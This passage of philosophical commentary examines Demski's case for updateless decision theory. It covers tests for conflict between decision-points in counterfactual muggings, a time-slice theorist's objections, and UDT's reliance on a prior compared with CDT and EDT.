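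He suggests one test for conflict, which a set of choices fails if some other set would be better by the preferences of at least one decision-point and worse by those of none. Suppose that the preferences at each decision-point in a mugging concern only the payoff under the coin result observed there. In the symmetrical mugging, where Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, always paying gains $90 at each decision-point, so always refusing fails the test. In Nesov's mugging, paying costs $10 at the decision-point after heads, so refusing passes. The test supports UDT when every decision-point gains, but does not require anyone to pay for a prize that only a counterfactual self would receive.

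Demski also considers a test based on his proposal for bargaining between hypotheses. It groups possible worlds by what the agent might care about, and rules out choices that could be improved for one group without making another worse off. As with the bargain, the agent may refuse to pay Omega if heads and tails belong to different groups, but here the reason is that she wants her money in the real world. Demski says he has not fully worked out the test. Its recommendation depends on how far the agent's concern extends, so she can be free of inner conflict whether she pays or refuses.

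A time-slice theorist would deny that a person's decisions at different times are like the parts of a shark. The shark's skin and teeth exist together and keep one animal alive, but Monday's self and Tuesday's self never exist at the same time, and the self who sees tails in the mugging never exists. She can agree that two selves should cooperate where both would gain, as two strangers should. To persuade her to accept a loss for another self's benefit, Demski would need to show that she already cares about that self, and his own proposal allows that she may not.

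Demski also concedes that UDT needs a prior, which CDT and EDT do not. For any problem with observation calibration, there is a prior with which UDT gives the best procedure, but no single UDT procedure is best for all such problems. The problem specifies the agent's current beliefs, but she has to supply the prior herself. EDT needs only the decision-point, and CDT needs the decision-point and causal information. Demski thinks needing a prior is a small drawback for agents designed around one, but a large drawback for agents whose basic concepts change as they learn, because their original prior may not describe the possibilities they now consider. He suggests including a prior in the agent's present state, with her current credences, and letting her revise it. A time-slice theorist could accept that the agent has such a prior now, but would still ask why it should guide her choice when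 her current credences include everything she has learned since.
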